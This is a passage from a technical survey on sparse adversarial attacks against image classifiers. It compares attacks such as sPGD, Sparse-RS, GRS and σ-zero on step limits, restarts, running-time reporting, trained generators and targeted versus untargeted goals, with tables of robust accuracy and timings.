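Zhong and Liu recorded the average number of iterations sPGD and Sparse-RS needed for the images they broke on three CIFAR-10 networks. On the networks trained against l-infinity and l1 attacks, sPGD needed clearly fewer iterations than Sparse-RS. On sTRADES, Sparse-RS still required many queries per success. But these averages cover only successes, and in their tests Sparse-RS broke 28% of all test images on sTRADES, compared with 5% to 8% for the two versions of sPGD. An attack that also breaks the harder images would likely have a high average.

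They also plotted robust accuracy against the number of iterations, from 20 to 10,000. On networks other than sTRADES, sPGD was much stronger than Sparse-RS at limits below 1,000. Sparse-RS became drastically weaker with fewer than 100 iterations, and robust accuracy under Sparse-RS had still not levelled off at 10,000.

The distribution of iteration counts determines such a curve. Robust accuracy after t steps is the share of images that the model classified correctly at the start, minus the share that the attack has broken by step t. For example, if a model classifies 90% of the test images correctly and the attack breaks 50% of all test images in the first 100 steps, another 20% by step 1,000 and another 10% by step 10,000, robust accuracy falls to 40%, then 20%, then 10%. When the attack needs many steps to break some images, the curve keeps falling late in the run.

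The curve also gives the total number of steps. If u(t) is the number of images still unbroken after t steps, then

$$\text{total steps} = \sum_{t=0}^{M-1} u(t),$$

because an image that breaks at step s appears in the sum exactly s times. Dividing by the number of test images gives the area under the robust-accuracy curve, which is the average number of steps per image. Since the curve never rises, this average is at least the final robust accuracy times the limit. At 10,000 steps, GRS left a robust accuracy of 58.0% on sTRADES, so it must have used at least 5,800 steps per test image there. On one network trained against l-infinity attacks it left 3.1%, for which the same bound is only 310.

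Logarithmic axes, which Zhong and Liu use, make the early steps easier to see but obscure how much of the running time the later steps take. On an axis from 20 to 10,000, the range from 1,000 to 10,000 fills only 37% of the width but contains 90% of the possible steps. Plotting against iterations also favours sPGD over Sparse-RS, because one sPGD iteration takes as much computation as three queries.

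Curves for different attacks can cross, so the step limit may decide which attack appears strongest. On the l-infinity network in these plots, sPGD led at low limits, but at 10,000 iterations Sparse-RS left a robust accuracy of 8.5%, compared with 9.1% for the better version of sPGD. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that an earlier version of GRS also led Sparse-RS early in the search on ImageNet, but it slowed down once it was swapping only one or two pixels per step and finished slightly behind on two of the five networks.

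A curve taken from one long run may also understate what an attack can do with fewer steps. Sparse-RS and GRS scale their swap schedules to the step limit. With the schedule shown earlier for k = 20, they start swapping single pixels after step 4,000 if the limit is 10,000, but after step 400 if the limit is 1,000. The first 1,000 steps of the long run differ from a complete run of 1,000 steps, so a fair comparison at a low limit needs a separate run.

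### Step limits for σ-zero

σ-zero also depends on its limit, because its step size shrinks along a curve that spans the whole run. Cinà and colleagues used 1,000 iterations in their main tests and repeated the comparison of minimum-count attacks with only 100. σ-zero still found an adversarial example for every image on every network, while the success rates of most competing attacks fell. They warn that such failures lead evaluators to overestimate robustness.

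However, a 100% success rate does not show that 100 iterations are enough, because σ-zero may change any number of features, and a run that stops too early can succeed with far more changes than necessary. For a minimum-count attack, the evaluator should plot either the median number of changed features or the share of images that need no more than k changes against the step limit. The curve has flattened when extra iterations no longer improve the result.

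When the evaluator only wants to know whether k features are enough, σ-zero can stop at its first success within that budget, so its running time again depends on the image. With early stopping and a budget of 24 features, the average fell from 2,000 queries (by Cinà and colleagues' count) to 650 on the CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks and to 1,330 on the one trained against l1 attacks. On the standard ImageNet network, with a budget of 100 features, it fell to 190.

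Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks at 2,500 and 5,000 iterations, giving Sparse-RS twice as many queries each time. They report that σ-zero consistently outperformed the other attacks or complemented them. The longer runs matter because the main comparison allowed Sparse-RS only 2,000 queries, which they describe as a lower bound for its convergence. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 queries, so results at 2,000 probably understate its strength.

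### One long run or several shorter ones

If the attack has not broken some images by the step limit, an evaluator can run it longer or restart it with a different random seed. In the additive model, restarting is always worse, because the search never gets stuck and a restart discards the helpful pixels already found. A real search can get stuck on a set of pixels that no single swap improves, and a restart may avoid that set.

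*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the two options for the earlier version of GRS. A single run of up to 23,000 steps uses at most 69,000 forward-pass units per image, and two runs of 10,000 steps with different seeds use at most 60,000. Robust accuracy was lower with the two shorter runs on nine of 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, the same on one and higher on three. The table includes the largest difference in each direction. sAT is another network trained on sPGD examples.

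| Network and budget | One run of 10,000 | Two runs of 10,000 | One run of 23,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against l2 attacks, k = 20 | 8.5% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Standard training, k = 5 | 5.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Trained against l-infinity attacks, k = 20 | 5.3% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| sAT, k = 20 | 34.2% | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| sTRADES, k = 20 | 58.0% | 55.8% | 55.3% |

On the three networks at the top of the table, running the attack again with a second seed broke between 21% and 25% of the images that had survived one run. On sAT and sTRADES, it broke only 4% to 5%, and the long run broke slightly more. This suggests that most survivors on those two networks resist this attack whatever the seed, while many on the other three had survived by chance.

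The overall advantage of restarts is small. Averaged over the 13 configurations, two shorter runs left robust accuracy about 0.3 points lower than the long run did, and two of their nine wins were by a single image each. Under its stretched schedule, the long run spent 13,800 steps in the final phase, where each swap exchanges a single pixel, compared with 12,000 for the two shorter runs together, so it did not lack time for fine adjustments. But this version of GRS had no tabu list, so it could waste late steps on pixels it had just tried. The final version may gain more from a long run.

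How often to restart depends on how quickly an attack stops making progress. PGD0 gets trapped easily, and the same paper split its 10,000 steps into 100 restarts of 100 steps. Zhong and Liu use only 20 iterations per image when they train networks with sPGD, so they wait until the mask has stayed the same for ten iterations, instead of three, before drawing new pixel scores. Frequent restarts would leave too little time to refine a perturbation.

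### A procedure for choosing the limit

A small pilot run is usually enough to choose a sensible limit and predict the cost:

1. Draw a random sample of a few hundred test images, run the attack with a generous limit such as 10,000 steps, and record the step at which each image breaks.
2. Plot the share of unbroken images against the number of steps.
3. Look for the point where the curve flattens. One workable rule is to take the smallest limit at which doubling the number of steps would break no more than 0.5% of the images.
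4. Multiply the area under the curve up to that limit by the number of test images and by the cost of a step in forward-pass units.
5. Run the full test set with the chosen limit and save every successful perturbation.
6. Rerun only the survivors with a longer limit, and with another seed or a different attack if possible. Count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

Suppose a pilot on 200 images leaves 30 unbroken after 2,000 steps, 24 after 4,000 and 23 after 8,000. Raising the limit from 2,000 steps to 4,000 breaks another 3% of the sample, and raising it to 8,000 breaks 0.5% more, so the rule gives a limit of 4,000. On a full test set of 10,000 images, about 1,200 would remain unbroken and use 4.8 million steps in total. Rerunning them with a limit of 20,000 would take up to 24 million more.

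The rerun takes more computation than using the long limit from the start, because easy images stop early under either limit and the survivors have to repeat their first 4,000 steps. But it lets the evaluator see how many images are left before starting the long run, and use the extra steps on a different search. If the rerun breaks only ten of the 1,200 survivors, robust accuracy falls by 0.1 points and the first limit was adequate. If it breaks 300, accuracy falls by three points, the first limit was much too low, and the remaining 900 are worth running again.

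A pilot can miss rare late successes. If the attack succeeds on 0.5% of all images only after the chosen limit, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The rerun on all surviving images checks for these late successes. It cannot change the result for any other image, because each of those already has a saved perturbation that fools the model.

Models being compared should get the same limits, seeds and reruns. Otherwise, the model whose surviving images were attacked less will look more robust. A model with more survivors will take longer to test, but shortening its run to save time would favour the model that most needs testing. It also helps to publish the share of images that broke in the second half of the allowed steps. If that share is substantial, robust accuracy would probably have fallen further with a higher limit.

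### The cost of finding the smallest pixel budget

Even with a well-chosen step limit, a fixed-budget attack tests only one pixel budget, k. A binary search can find the smallest budget that works by halving the remaining range with each run. If K pixels are known to be enough, the search takes about log₂ K runs. Starting from the whole image, that is 10 runs for a CIFAR-10 image (1,024 pixels) and 16 for an ImageNet image (50,176 pixels).

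Failed runs take up most of the steps. If the smallest successful budget is 13 and the search starts from 64, the attack succeeds at 32 and 16, fails at 8 and 12, and succeeds at 14 and 13. If each success takes 300 steps and each failure runs to the limit of 10,000, the search takes 4 × 300 + 2 × 10,000 = 21,200 steps, about 70 times as many as one successful run. With Sparse-RS, that is 21,200 forward-pass units, compared with 3,000 for a standard σ-zero run, which looks for a small perturbation directly.

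The result is only an upper bound, because a random search can fail even when the budget is large enough. If the attack failed at 16 pixels in this example, the binary search would discard every smaller budget and return at least 17. Repeating a failed run with another seed reduces this risk but adds up to another 10,000 steps. Restoring unnecessary pixels after each success can also improve the result, and it takes less computation. If a perturbation of 32 pixels still works after the evaluator restores ten of them, the search can continue from 22.

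Some comparisons instead need one budget at which the attack succeeds on every test image. Césaire and colleagues looked for such a budget to compare Sparse-RS with their own attack, VFGA. VFGA is a white-box attack that changes one feature at a time, tries several random sizes for each change and stops when the model errs, so it needs no budget. For Sparse-RS on CIFAR-10, the smallest budget with full success was ten pixels for one network and seven for another, and the search took several hours. On ImageNet, the search took several days and found only near-optimal values of 100 and 70 pixels.

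In their results, they note this search as extra computation next to the number of model evaluations. Without that note, Sparse-RS would seem to need only 358 evaluations per image on the network with a budget of 100 pixels. They had to run the attack on the whole test set again for each new budget. An evaluator could shorten the search by starting each run with the images that took longest at the previous budget, since a single failure rules out full success.

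A shared budget is also too large for most images, because the hardest image determines it. On the ImageNet network that required 100 pixels, Sparse-RS changed a median of 300 features, or all three channels of 100 pixels. VFGA changed a median of 64 features, although its mean was 198 because some images needed many more. Césaire and colleagues point out that the best budget for Sparse-RS depends on the sample.

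An evaluator who needs results for only a few budgets can save many queries by running them from largest to smallest. An image that withstands 100 features should also withstand 50 and 24, so the later runs can skip it. Each image then reaches the step limit at most once. In tests by Cinà and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 attacks, Sparse-RS left 36.7%, 54.4% and 69.1% of images unbroken at 100, 50 and 24 features. At 2,000 queries per failure, three separate runs use about 3,200 queries per test image on failures. Skipping the images that survived a larger budget would reduce this to about 1,380.

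## Comparing running times fairly

Sparse attacks have a reputation for being slow, especially the sparsest ones. A fair test must run the attacks on the same networks and images under the same conditions, so the best evidence comes from comparisons within one paper.

### Does a sparser attack take longer?

A single algorithm usually takes longer to find a sparser perturbation. Sparse-RS needs more queries when it may change fewer pixels, and GreedyFool uses extra model evaluations to remove a fifth of the pixels it has changed. Cinà and colleagues time fixed-budget attacks at the smallest budget because the attacks need the most iterations there. But this pattern is little help in comparing two different algorithms, which may do very different amounts of work for the same result.

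*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) provides one test of the claim. It introduced PGD0 and a black-box attack called CornerSearch. CornerSearch first tries every pixel in each of the eight extreme colours. It then combines k of the most promising changes at random, and raises k by one until the model makes an error.

In the following pairs, the sparser attack was also slower. Times are in seconds per image. Zhu and colleagues state only seconds, but presumably also mean per image. FMN is a fast gradient attack that works with several norms.

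| Test | Faster attack | Sparser attack |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, CIFAR-10, mean pixels | SparseFool: 16.1 in 1.0 s | CornerSearch: 2.75 in 3.6 s |
| Croce and Hein, ImageNet subset, mean pixels | SparseFool: 143 in 17 s | CornerSearch: 107 in 953 s |
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, targeted, mean features | GreedyFool: 289 in 0.43 s | Homotopy: 165 in 22.6 s |
| Zhu and colleagues, ImageNet, targeted, mean features | GreedyFool: 10,837 in 71.5 s | Homotopy: 2,706 in 517 s |
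| Cinà and colleagues, CIFAR-10, median features | FMN: 26 in 0.59 s | σ-zero: 11 in 0.73 s |
| Cinà and colleagues, ImageNet, median features | FMN: 12 in 0.73 s | σ-zero: 5 in 1.18 s |

Two of these rows are weaker evidence than they look. On CIFAR-10, the homotopy attack may not have changed fewer pixels than GreedyFool, because its 165 features could be spread over anywhere from 55 to 165 pixels, while GreedyFool's 289 could fit in as few as 97. On the ImageNet subset, CornerSearch's average leaves out the images on which it failed, about 7% of the total.

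Other pairs contradict the claim. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein also ran the black-box Pointwise Attack, which took 22 seconds and changed 4.6 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack took 283 seconds and changed 16.6. Both were slower and less sparse than CornerSearch. On MNIST, PGD0 was the strongest attack at every tested budget of four pixels or more. It took 0.06 seconds per budget, while CornerSearch took 9.8 seconds.

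The homotopy attack also changed fewer features and ran faster than two older attacks, SAPF and StrAttack. SAPF treats the choice of features as an integer-programming problem, and StrAttack looks for perturbations that fall into groups. In the targeted CIFAR-10 test of Zhu and colleagues, SAPF changed 518 features and took 100 seconds, StrAttack changed 546 and took 143 seconds, and the homotopy attack changed 165 and took 22.6 seconds. On ImageNet, the two older attacks changed about 20 times as many features as the homotopy attack and took three to four times as long. The comparison somewhat favours the homotopy attack because it has a built-in limit on the size of each change, while Zhu and colleagues had to tune the other two until their largest changes were of similar size.

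σ-zero gives a mixed result. It was sparser and faster than the boundary attack from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, when that attack started from an image the network already misclassified. But σ-zero was slower than FMN on all ten networks in the main comparison, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8. It improves on the sparsity of the fastest attacks at a small cost in time, and on the speed of the sparsest ones.

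If an evaluator discards every attack that another attack beats on both sparsity and time, the remaining attacks will always show a trade-off. Any sparser attack among them must be slower, since otherwise the less sparse one would have been discarded. Only the size of the trade-off is therefore informative. On CIFAR-10, moving from FMN to σ-zero lowers the median number of perturbed features by 15 and adds 0.14 seconds per image. Moving from GreedyFool to the homotopy attack lowers the mean number by 124 and adds 22 seconds.

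### Repeated runs

A reported running time often covers only part of the evaluation. Croce and Hein report 0.19 seconds for PGD0 on CIFAR-10, but that is for one value of the budget k. They ran the attack at ten values to draw a curve of robust accuracy, which takes about 1.9 seconds. CornerSearch covers every budget in one run of 3.6 seconds. So PGD0 is 19 times as fast for a single budget but only about twice as fast for the whole curve. On the ImageNet subset, it is 73 times as fast for a single budget but would be only about 7 times as fast for the whole curve.

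Reported running times can also leave out the repeated runs needed for tuning. SAPF and StrAttack need several complete runs to find a sparsity weight that gives a successful and sparse perturbation. Zhu and colleagues say the homotopy attack is faster because the older attacks need these reruns. Timing only the run with the best weight would have made the older attacks look much faster, even though nobody could have known that weight in advance.

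Restarts and target classes multiply the time as well. Zhong and Liu ran PGD0 once as an untargeted attack and once for each of the nine wrong classes, with 300 iterations and five restarts each. That allows 10 × 300 × 5 = 15,000 steps per image, although each individual run has only 300. The effect is visible in their timings for sTRADES, the network trained to resist sPGD, with a budget of 20 pixels:

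| Attack | Minutes per 1,000 images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| sPGD, projected | 42 | 84.6% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 45 | 81.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 59 | 61.8% |
| SparseFool | 92 | 88.3% |
| SAIF | 122 | 84.9% |
| sAA | 148 | 61.7% |
| CornerSearch | 604 | 69.9% |
| PGD0 | 750 | 86.1% |

PGD0 took the longest and was the second weakest. These times are close to the worst case because most images on this network survive most attacks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, unprojected sPGD, the first attack in sAA, breaks 100.0% of the images at the same budget, so sAA would take far less than 148 minutes.

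### Time spent outside the model

Counting model evaluations would remove many of these differences, but it would leave out the attacks' own computation. In the tests by Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero and the boundary attack both used about 2,000 queries per image, but on the standard ImageNet network σ-zero took 1.18 seconds and the boundary attack took 232 seconds. Nearly all of that gap must come from the optimisation problem that the boundary attack solves between queries. Cinà and colleagues describe the attack's individual steps as requiring a lot of computation.

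Reported speedups are worth recomputing from the paper's table. Cinà and colleagues write that σ-zero is 10 times faster than the boundary attack on one CIFAR-10 network and 100 times faster on one ImageNet network, but the times they list give ratios of about 7 and 74.

Limited memory can also increase running time. VFGA, the attack that adds one feature at a time, needed more than the 40 GB available on ImageNet at the usual batch size, so Cinà and colleagues reran it with smaller batches, which made it slower. Its times of 1.2 to 34 seconds per image therefore depend on the graphics card's memory as well as on the algorithm.

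GRS, the gradient-guided random search, has a larger speed advantage over sAA in seconds than in forward-pass units. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster on CIFAR-10 than the three attacks in sAA combined. Based on units alone, 30,000 for GRS and 70,000 for sAA, it would be only 2.3 times faster. The difference is probably due to Sparse-RS, whose 10,000 queries took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long as 10,000 gradient steps. If all gradient runs, including GRS, take about the same time, sAA's two sPGD runs and one Sparse-RS run together take 3.6 to 5.1 times as long as GRS, which nearly matches the measured range.

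That speed-up from GRS applies to the sAA attacks run in full. An ordinary sAA run skips images it has already broken, so the speed-up approaches the reported factor only on networks that still classify most images correctly under attack.

### Why times from different papers do not compare

The same attack on the same collection of images can have very different published times. The next table gives seconds per CIFAR-10 image, with the range over four networks for Cinà and colleagues:

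| Attack | Croce and Hein | Zhong and Liu | Cinà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 0.19 | 45 | 0.35 to 0.78 |
| SparseFool | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.6 to 11.3 |
| CornerSearch | 3.6 | 36 | – |
| Sparse-RS | – | 3.5 | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| sPGD, projected | – | 2.5 | 0.17 to 0.41 |

In the only column where both attacks ran with Zhong and Liu's settings, PGD0 takes 13 times as long as Sparse-RS. Comparing PGD0's time in the first column with Sparse-RS's in the second would make PGD0 seem 19 times as fast.

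Most of the 240-fold range in running times for PGD0 comes from the settings. Croce and Hein allowed 20 iterations and 10 restarts, or 200 steps per image, while Zhong and Liu allowed 15,000 steps, 75 times as many. The remaining factor of about three has to come from differences in the network, the machine, the code and how often the attack stopped early.

The two reported times per image for sPGD differ 15-fold, almost entirely because the attack ran for different numbers of iterations. The time per iteration differs by only about a fifth. Zhong and Liu used an NVIDIA V100 graphics card and a limit of 10,000 iterations. Since 84.6% of the images survived, the average image must have taken about 8,500 to 9,000 iterations, at 0.3 milliseconds per iteration. Cinà and colleagues used the newer A100, a limit of 1,000 iterations and different batch sizes. On their network trained against l1 attacks,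 which probably has the same architecture as sTRADES, sPGD ran for about 700 iterations per image and took 0.17 seconds, or 0.24 milliseconds per iteration.

This makes sPGD a rough control for the speed of the two machines. On the same two networks, a step of PGD0 took about 3 milliseconds for Zhong and Liu and 0.35 for Cinà and colleagues, although each step needs one forward and one backward pass in both cases. Because sPGD doesn't show a similar difference, hardware isn't the main cause of this gap of more than eightfold. It most likely comes from the code or from how the code handles batches.

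Implementation can affect sparsity too. When Croce and Hein ran a software library's version of Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack on MNIST, it changed 46 pixels on average, with a success rate of 88%. Carlini and Wagner had reported 16 pixels and a 100% success rate on the harder, targeted task. The networks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the running time measured for this attack on MNIST, 300 seconds per image, reflects one version and its settings more than the algorithm.

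Running times may not be comparable even between two tables in the same paper. In the main comparison by Cinà and colleagues, three attacks that each used 2,000 queries took almost twice as long on a CIFAR-10 network trained against l2 attacks as on one trained against l-infinity attacks. In their fixed-budget comparison, the order was reversed: PGD0, also with 2,000 queries, took 0.57 seconds on the l2-trained network and 0.78 on the other. Early stopping also cut σ-zero's queries on the l2-trained network by a factor of three but its time by a factor of eight, so fewer queries can't explain the whole reduction in time. One possible cause is other programs running on the machine, which an evaluator can check for by repeating the measurement.

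### How time grows with image size

Croce and Hein used ImageNet images with 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and Zhu and colleagues used ImageNet images with 87 times as many. The running times below, from 2019 and 2021, are too old to predict today's times, but the growth factors are still useful.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 1.0 s | 17 s | 17-fold |
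| PGD0, one budget | 0.19 s | 13 s | 68-fold |
| CornerSearch | 3.6 s | 953 s | 265-fold |
| GreedyFool, targeted | 0.43 s | 71.5 s | 166-fold |
| Homotopy, targeted | 22.6 s | 517 s | 23-fold |
| SAPF, targeted | 100 s | 1,590 s | 16-fold |

The number of pixels alone predicts none of these factors well. The ImageNet networks are also larger, so each evaluation takes longer. An attack may also have to change more pixels before the network makes an error. GreedyFool changed 37 times as many features on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but its time per changed feature grew only about fourfold, from 1.5 to 6.6 milliseconds.

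CornerSearch first tests every pixel in eight colours, which takes about 401,000 evaluations for an ImageNet image, compared with 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 image. It then tries up to 9,000 combinations for each value of k, so an image that needs 50 pixels, the median, may take another 441,000 evaluations. Zhong and Liu left CornerSearch out of their tests on 100 ImageNet classes because each run would have taken nearly a week on one graphics card. If that estimate refers to their 500 test images, it comes to about 1,200 seconds per image, close to what Croce and Hein measured.

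The running time of an attack with a fixed number of iterations grows more slowly with image size, because only the time per iteration changes. With 1,000 iterations, σ-zero took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds on the four CIFAR-10 networks and 1.2 to 5.7 seconds on four ImageNet networks. But the boundary attack took 3 to 5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 178 to 232 seconds on ImageNet, with the same number of queries. A speed ranking from CIFAR-10 may therefore be badly wrong for larger images. The homotopy attack took 53 times as long as GreedyFool on CIFAR-10 but only seven times as long on ImageNet.

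### Trained generators

All the attacks above start a new search for each image. A generator is a neural network that learns to produce perturbations, so a new image needs only a pass through the network. The generator in TSAA, published in 2022, produces a mask that selects pixels and a set of values for them. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) describes TSAA as generating attacks substantially faster than gradient-based methods.

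Training the generator takes time before the first image, so the saving depends on how many images follow. If training takes T seconds, the search attack takes s seconds per image and the generator takes g, the two are even after

$$n = \frac{T}{s-g}$$

images. With a hypothetical training time of 20 hours and a saving of 2 seconds per image, that is 36,000 images.

Forward-pass units give a rough estimate that doesn't depend on the machine. Song and Jung train each generator for 15 epochs, or passes over the ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million images. In each epoch, each image needs a forward and a backward pass through the attacked network, which together count as 3 units. Training therefore takes at least 15 × 1.28 million × 3 = 57.6 million units, before counting the generator's own computation. They ran sPGD with 500 iterations, or at most 1,500 units per image. On these figures,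 training a generator takes as much computation as running sPGD on about 38,000 images. They tested sPGD on 5,000 images, which takes at most about an eighth of the computation of training.

The estimate favours the generator because sPGD stops when it succeeds. If sPGD needed 50 iterations on average, the break-even point would rise to 384,000 images.

Tuning raises the break-even number further. The training objective includes a weight on sparsity, but its effect on density (the share of pixels changed) is known only after training. To reach a chosen density, TSAA needs repeated training runs, and two later generators need extra stages or fine-tuning. Three full runs triple T and therefore the break-even number.

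Song and Jung reduce this tuning with a feedback rule. After each epoch, the rule raises the sparsity weight if the average density is above the target and lowers it if the density is below. With a target of 10%, three kinds of generator ended with densities between 9.99% and 10.89% after a single training run. Song and Jung still had to lower TSAA's usual starting weight because it drove the density to zero.

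The break-even formula is also valid only if both methods are equally effective, which they aren't here. The generators fooled the network used for training on 75% to 88% of the images, compared with almost 100% for sPGD and PGD0 at about the same density. An evaluator with full access to that network would therefore miss many vulnerable images by using the generator, however many images it processed. A density of 10% is also not very sparse. It amounts to about 5,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, though Song and Jung limit each change to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.

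Generators are more useful for transfer, where the attacker builds a perturbation on one network and tries it on another without querying the second. With feedback, the best generator fooled five unseen convolutional networks on 42.1% of images on average, against 20.3% for the best search attack. But this comparison limits only the average density. When Song and Jung counted only successes in which the individual image's density stayed within 10%, TSAA without feedback fell to 6.4% because more than 60% of its perturbations exceeded the limit, while unprojected sPGD reached 13.6%. TSAA with feedback was again ahead.

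### What to report with a running time

A published time is useful to others if it comes with the following:

- **Machine and batches.** Name the graphics card and the batch size, and state whether finished images leave the batch. Give the peak memory use if an attack needed smaller batches than its rivals.
- **Network and images.** Give the architecture, the training method, the image size and the number of images, and state whether the attack skipped images that the network already misclassified.
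- **The task.** Give the goal (targeted or untargeted), the budget in pixels or features, and any limit on the size of each change.
- **All repeats.** List the step limit, restarts, target classes, budgets and tuning runs, and give the total time for everything that the reported result required.
- **Stopping rule.** State whether the attack stops at its first success, and give the average number of steps over all images, including those it never broke.
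- **Model evaluations.** Report forward and backward passes separately, next to the seconds. A large mismatch between the two points to work outside the model or to slow code.
- **Strength at that speed.** Give the robust accuracy or the number of changed pixels from the same run that was timed, with the share of failures.
- **Code and repeat measurements.** Name the implementation and its version, run all competing attacks in the same session, and time each at least three times to show the spread.
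- **Training.** For a generator, report the training time separately, including discarded runs, and the number of images needed to break even.

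## Choosing between targeted and untargeted sparse attacks

A slow sparse attack may be easier to justify when the attacker needs one particular wrong class than when any error will do. A stronger rule of thumb is to use slow sparse attacks for targeted goals and fast dense attacks for untargeted ones. Two early works come close to this rule, but neither recommends it, and the argument for it is only partly sound.

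### Where the rule comes from

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attack remote models that return only a label. They train a substitute network to imitate the remote model, build adversarial images on the substitute, and submit them to the remote model. They build the images with either FGSM or JSMA, the saliency-map attack that several of these researchers had introduced the year before.

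Papernot and colleagues describe FGSM as well suited to producing many adversarial images quickly, but with fairly large perturbations that may be easier to detect. JSMA makes smaller perturbations but takes more computation, and they consider it suited to attacks that must reach a chosen class. Together, these remarks imply the rule, but Papernot and colleagues never combine them. They add in a footnote that researchers had already extended FGSM to chosen target classes.

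Papernot and colleagues don't follow the rule in their own experiments either. Their goal is untargeted, but they still test JSMA, counting any wrong label as a success. When JSMA could change 56 of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, an average of 14.7% of its images also fooled the attacked model. With 224 pixels, 55.5% did. FGSM and JSMA performed about equally well at the same l1 norm. Papernot and colleagues conclude that "the choice of algorithm depends on acceptable perturbations", meaning small changes to every feature or large changes to a few. They don't base this advice on the attacker's goal.

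The pairing itself appears in Norton and Qi (2017), in *ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND*, which describes a teaching tool. Users pick an attack on a web page and watch it alter a handwritten digit. For targeted attacks, the tool offers JSMA and a faster variant of it, and for untargeted attacks it offers FGSM. Norton and Qi explain that they wanted users to have a choice of goals and of norms, and three attacks were enough to provide both. They do not claim that sparse attacks suit targeted goals better. In fact, they describe the goal and the norm as two separate choices in the design of an attack, which gives four combinations:

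| | Any wrong class will do | One chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every feature | FGSM, PGD | FGSM with the target's loss, Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack |
| Changes to a few pixels | SparseFool, σ-zero, Sparse-RS | JSMA, SAIF, the homotopy attack |

The rule covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Norton and Qi also made a targeted attack faster. In a second paper on the tool, they report that JSMA took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds per digit, which they considered too slow for interactive use. Their variant scores only feature pairs in which one feature ranks among the most useful for the target class. It took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds and succeeded about as often.

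### Why a chosen class needs at least as many pixels

The best argument for the rule starts from a simple fact about minimum counts. Let n_t(x) be the smallest number of pixels that an attacker must change in image x to make the model output class t, and let n_u(x) be the smallest number that causes any error. Every error lands in some wrong class, so

$$n_u(x) = \min_{t \neq y} n_t(x),$$

where y is the true class. No target class can need fewer pixels than the untargeted minimum, and at least one needs exactly that many.

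Suppose a model can label a photograph of a dog as a dog, cat, horse, deer or ship. The table gives an invented minimum number of pixels that an attack must change to get each wrong label. Suppose also that a fast attack always changes 40% more pixels than this minimum. The last column uses the additive model of random swaps described earlier, with a budget of 20 pixels and 50 helpful pixels for each target class.

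| Target class | Fewest pixels | Fast attack | Pixels a perfect attack would save | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 7 | 2 | 117 |
| Horse | 10 | 14 | 4 | 300 |
| Deer | 15 | 21 | 6 | 644 |
| Ship | 20 | 28 | 8 | 2,071 |
| Average | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5 | 783 |

An untargeted attack only has to reach the cat class, so its minimum is 5 pixels, and a perfect attack saves 2 pixels compared with the fast one. For a random target class, the average saving is 5 pixels. If the perfect attack takes ten extra seconds per image in both cases, each saved pixel takes 5 seconds for the untargeted attack and 2 seconds for the targeted one.

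The argument also depends on a targeted attacker having few images to process. An attacker who wants one stop sign classified as a yield sign has time for a long search. At the homotopy attack's speed on ImageNet, 20 images would take under three hours, but 10,000 would take about 60 days.

Both steps of the argument have gaps. The extra time is unlikely to be the same for every class. In the example, the average number of steps is 6.7 times as high for a random target as for the cat class, but the number of pixels saved is only 2.5 times as high. If a better attack's running time grew in proportion to these step counts, each saved pixel would take more extra time in the targeted case.

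The inequality also holds for every norm, because Norton and Qi's definitions of the two minimum distances work with any norm. A dense attack therefore needs at least as large an ε to reach a chosen class as to cause any error. The inequality explains why targeted attacks are harder, but it gives no reason to make them sparse.

Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two classes. If a malware detector labels each program as malicious or benign, the only wrong label for a malicious program is benign, so every successful attack produces that label.

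### Pixel counts for the same attacks

Zhu and colleagues ran three attacks in both targeted and untargeted form, so their results can be used to test the argument on real networks. In the targeted tests, they attacked each image once for each of nine target classes and reported results for the easiest class, the average and the hardest class. The table shows the mean number of changed features, with the size of each change held at or near 0.05. Every attack succeeded on every image.

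| Network and attack | Untargeted | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, GreedyFool | 116 | 199 | 289 | 445 |
| CIFAR-10, SAPF | 352 | 314 | 518 | 594 |
| CIFAR-10, homotopy | 72 | 110 | 165 | 234 |
| ImageNet, GreedyFool | 1,128 | 8,937 | 10,837 | 12,197 |
| ImageNet, SAPF | 2,063 | 37,923 | 54,743 | 60,374 |
| ImageNet, homotopy | 387 | 2,399 | 2,706 | 3,065 |

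Attacks aimed at the average target class changed 1.5 to 2.5 times as many features as untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, and 7 to 27 times as many on ImageNet. The number of classes probably explains much of this difference. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, and some of them may closely resemble the true one. The "easiest target" on ImageNet is the easiest of nine random, mostly unrelated classes, and such a set would include the easiest of all 999 less than 1% of the time.

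On CIFAR-10, the nine targets cover every wrong class, so the first two columns would be equal if the attacks found true minima on the same images and the easiest class was chosen separately for each image. The columns differ, and SAPF even changed fewer features for the easiest target than with no target, which is impossible for true minima on the same images. Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 random images for the targeted tests and 5,000 for the untargeted ones, and their own attack minimised a different loss in each case. The gaps in the table therefore reflect the samples and the quality of the search as well as the difficulty of the goal. The homotopy attack's average target needed 2.3 times as many features as the untargeted attack, but 1.5 times as many as the easiest target.

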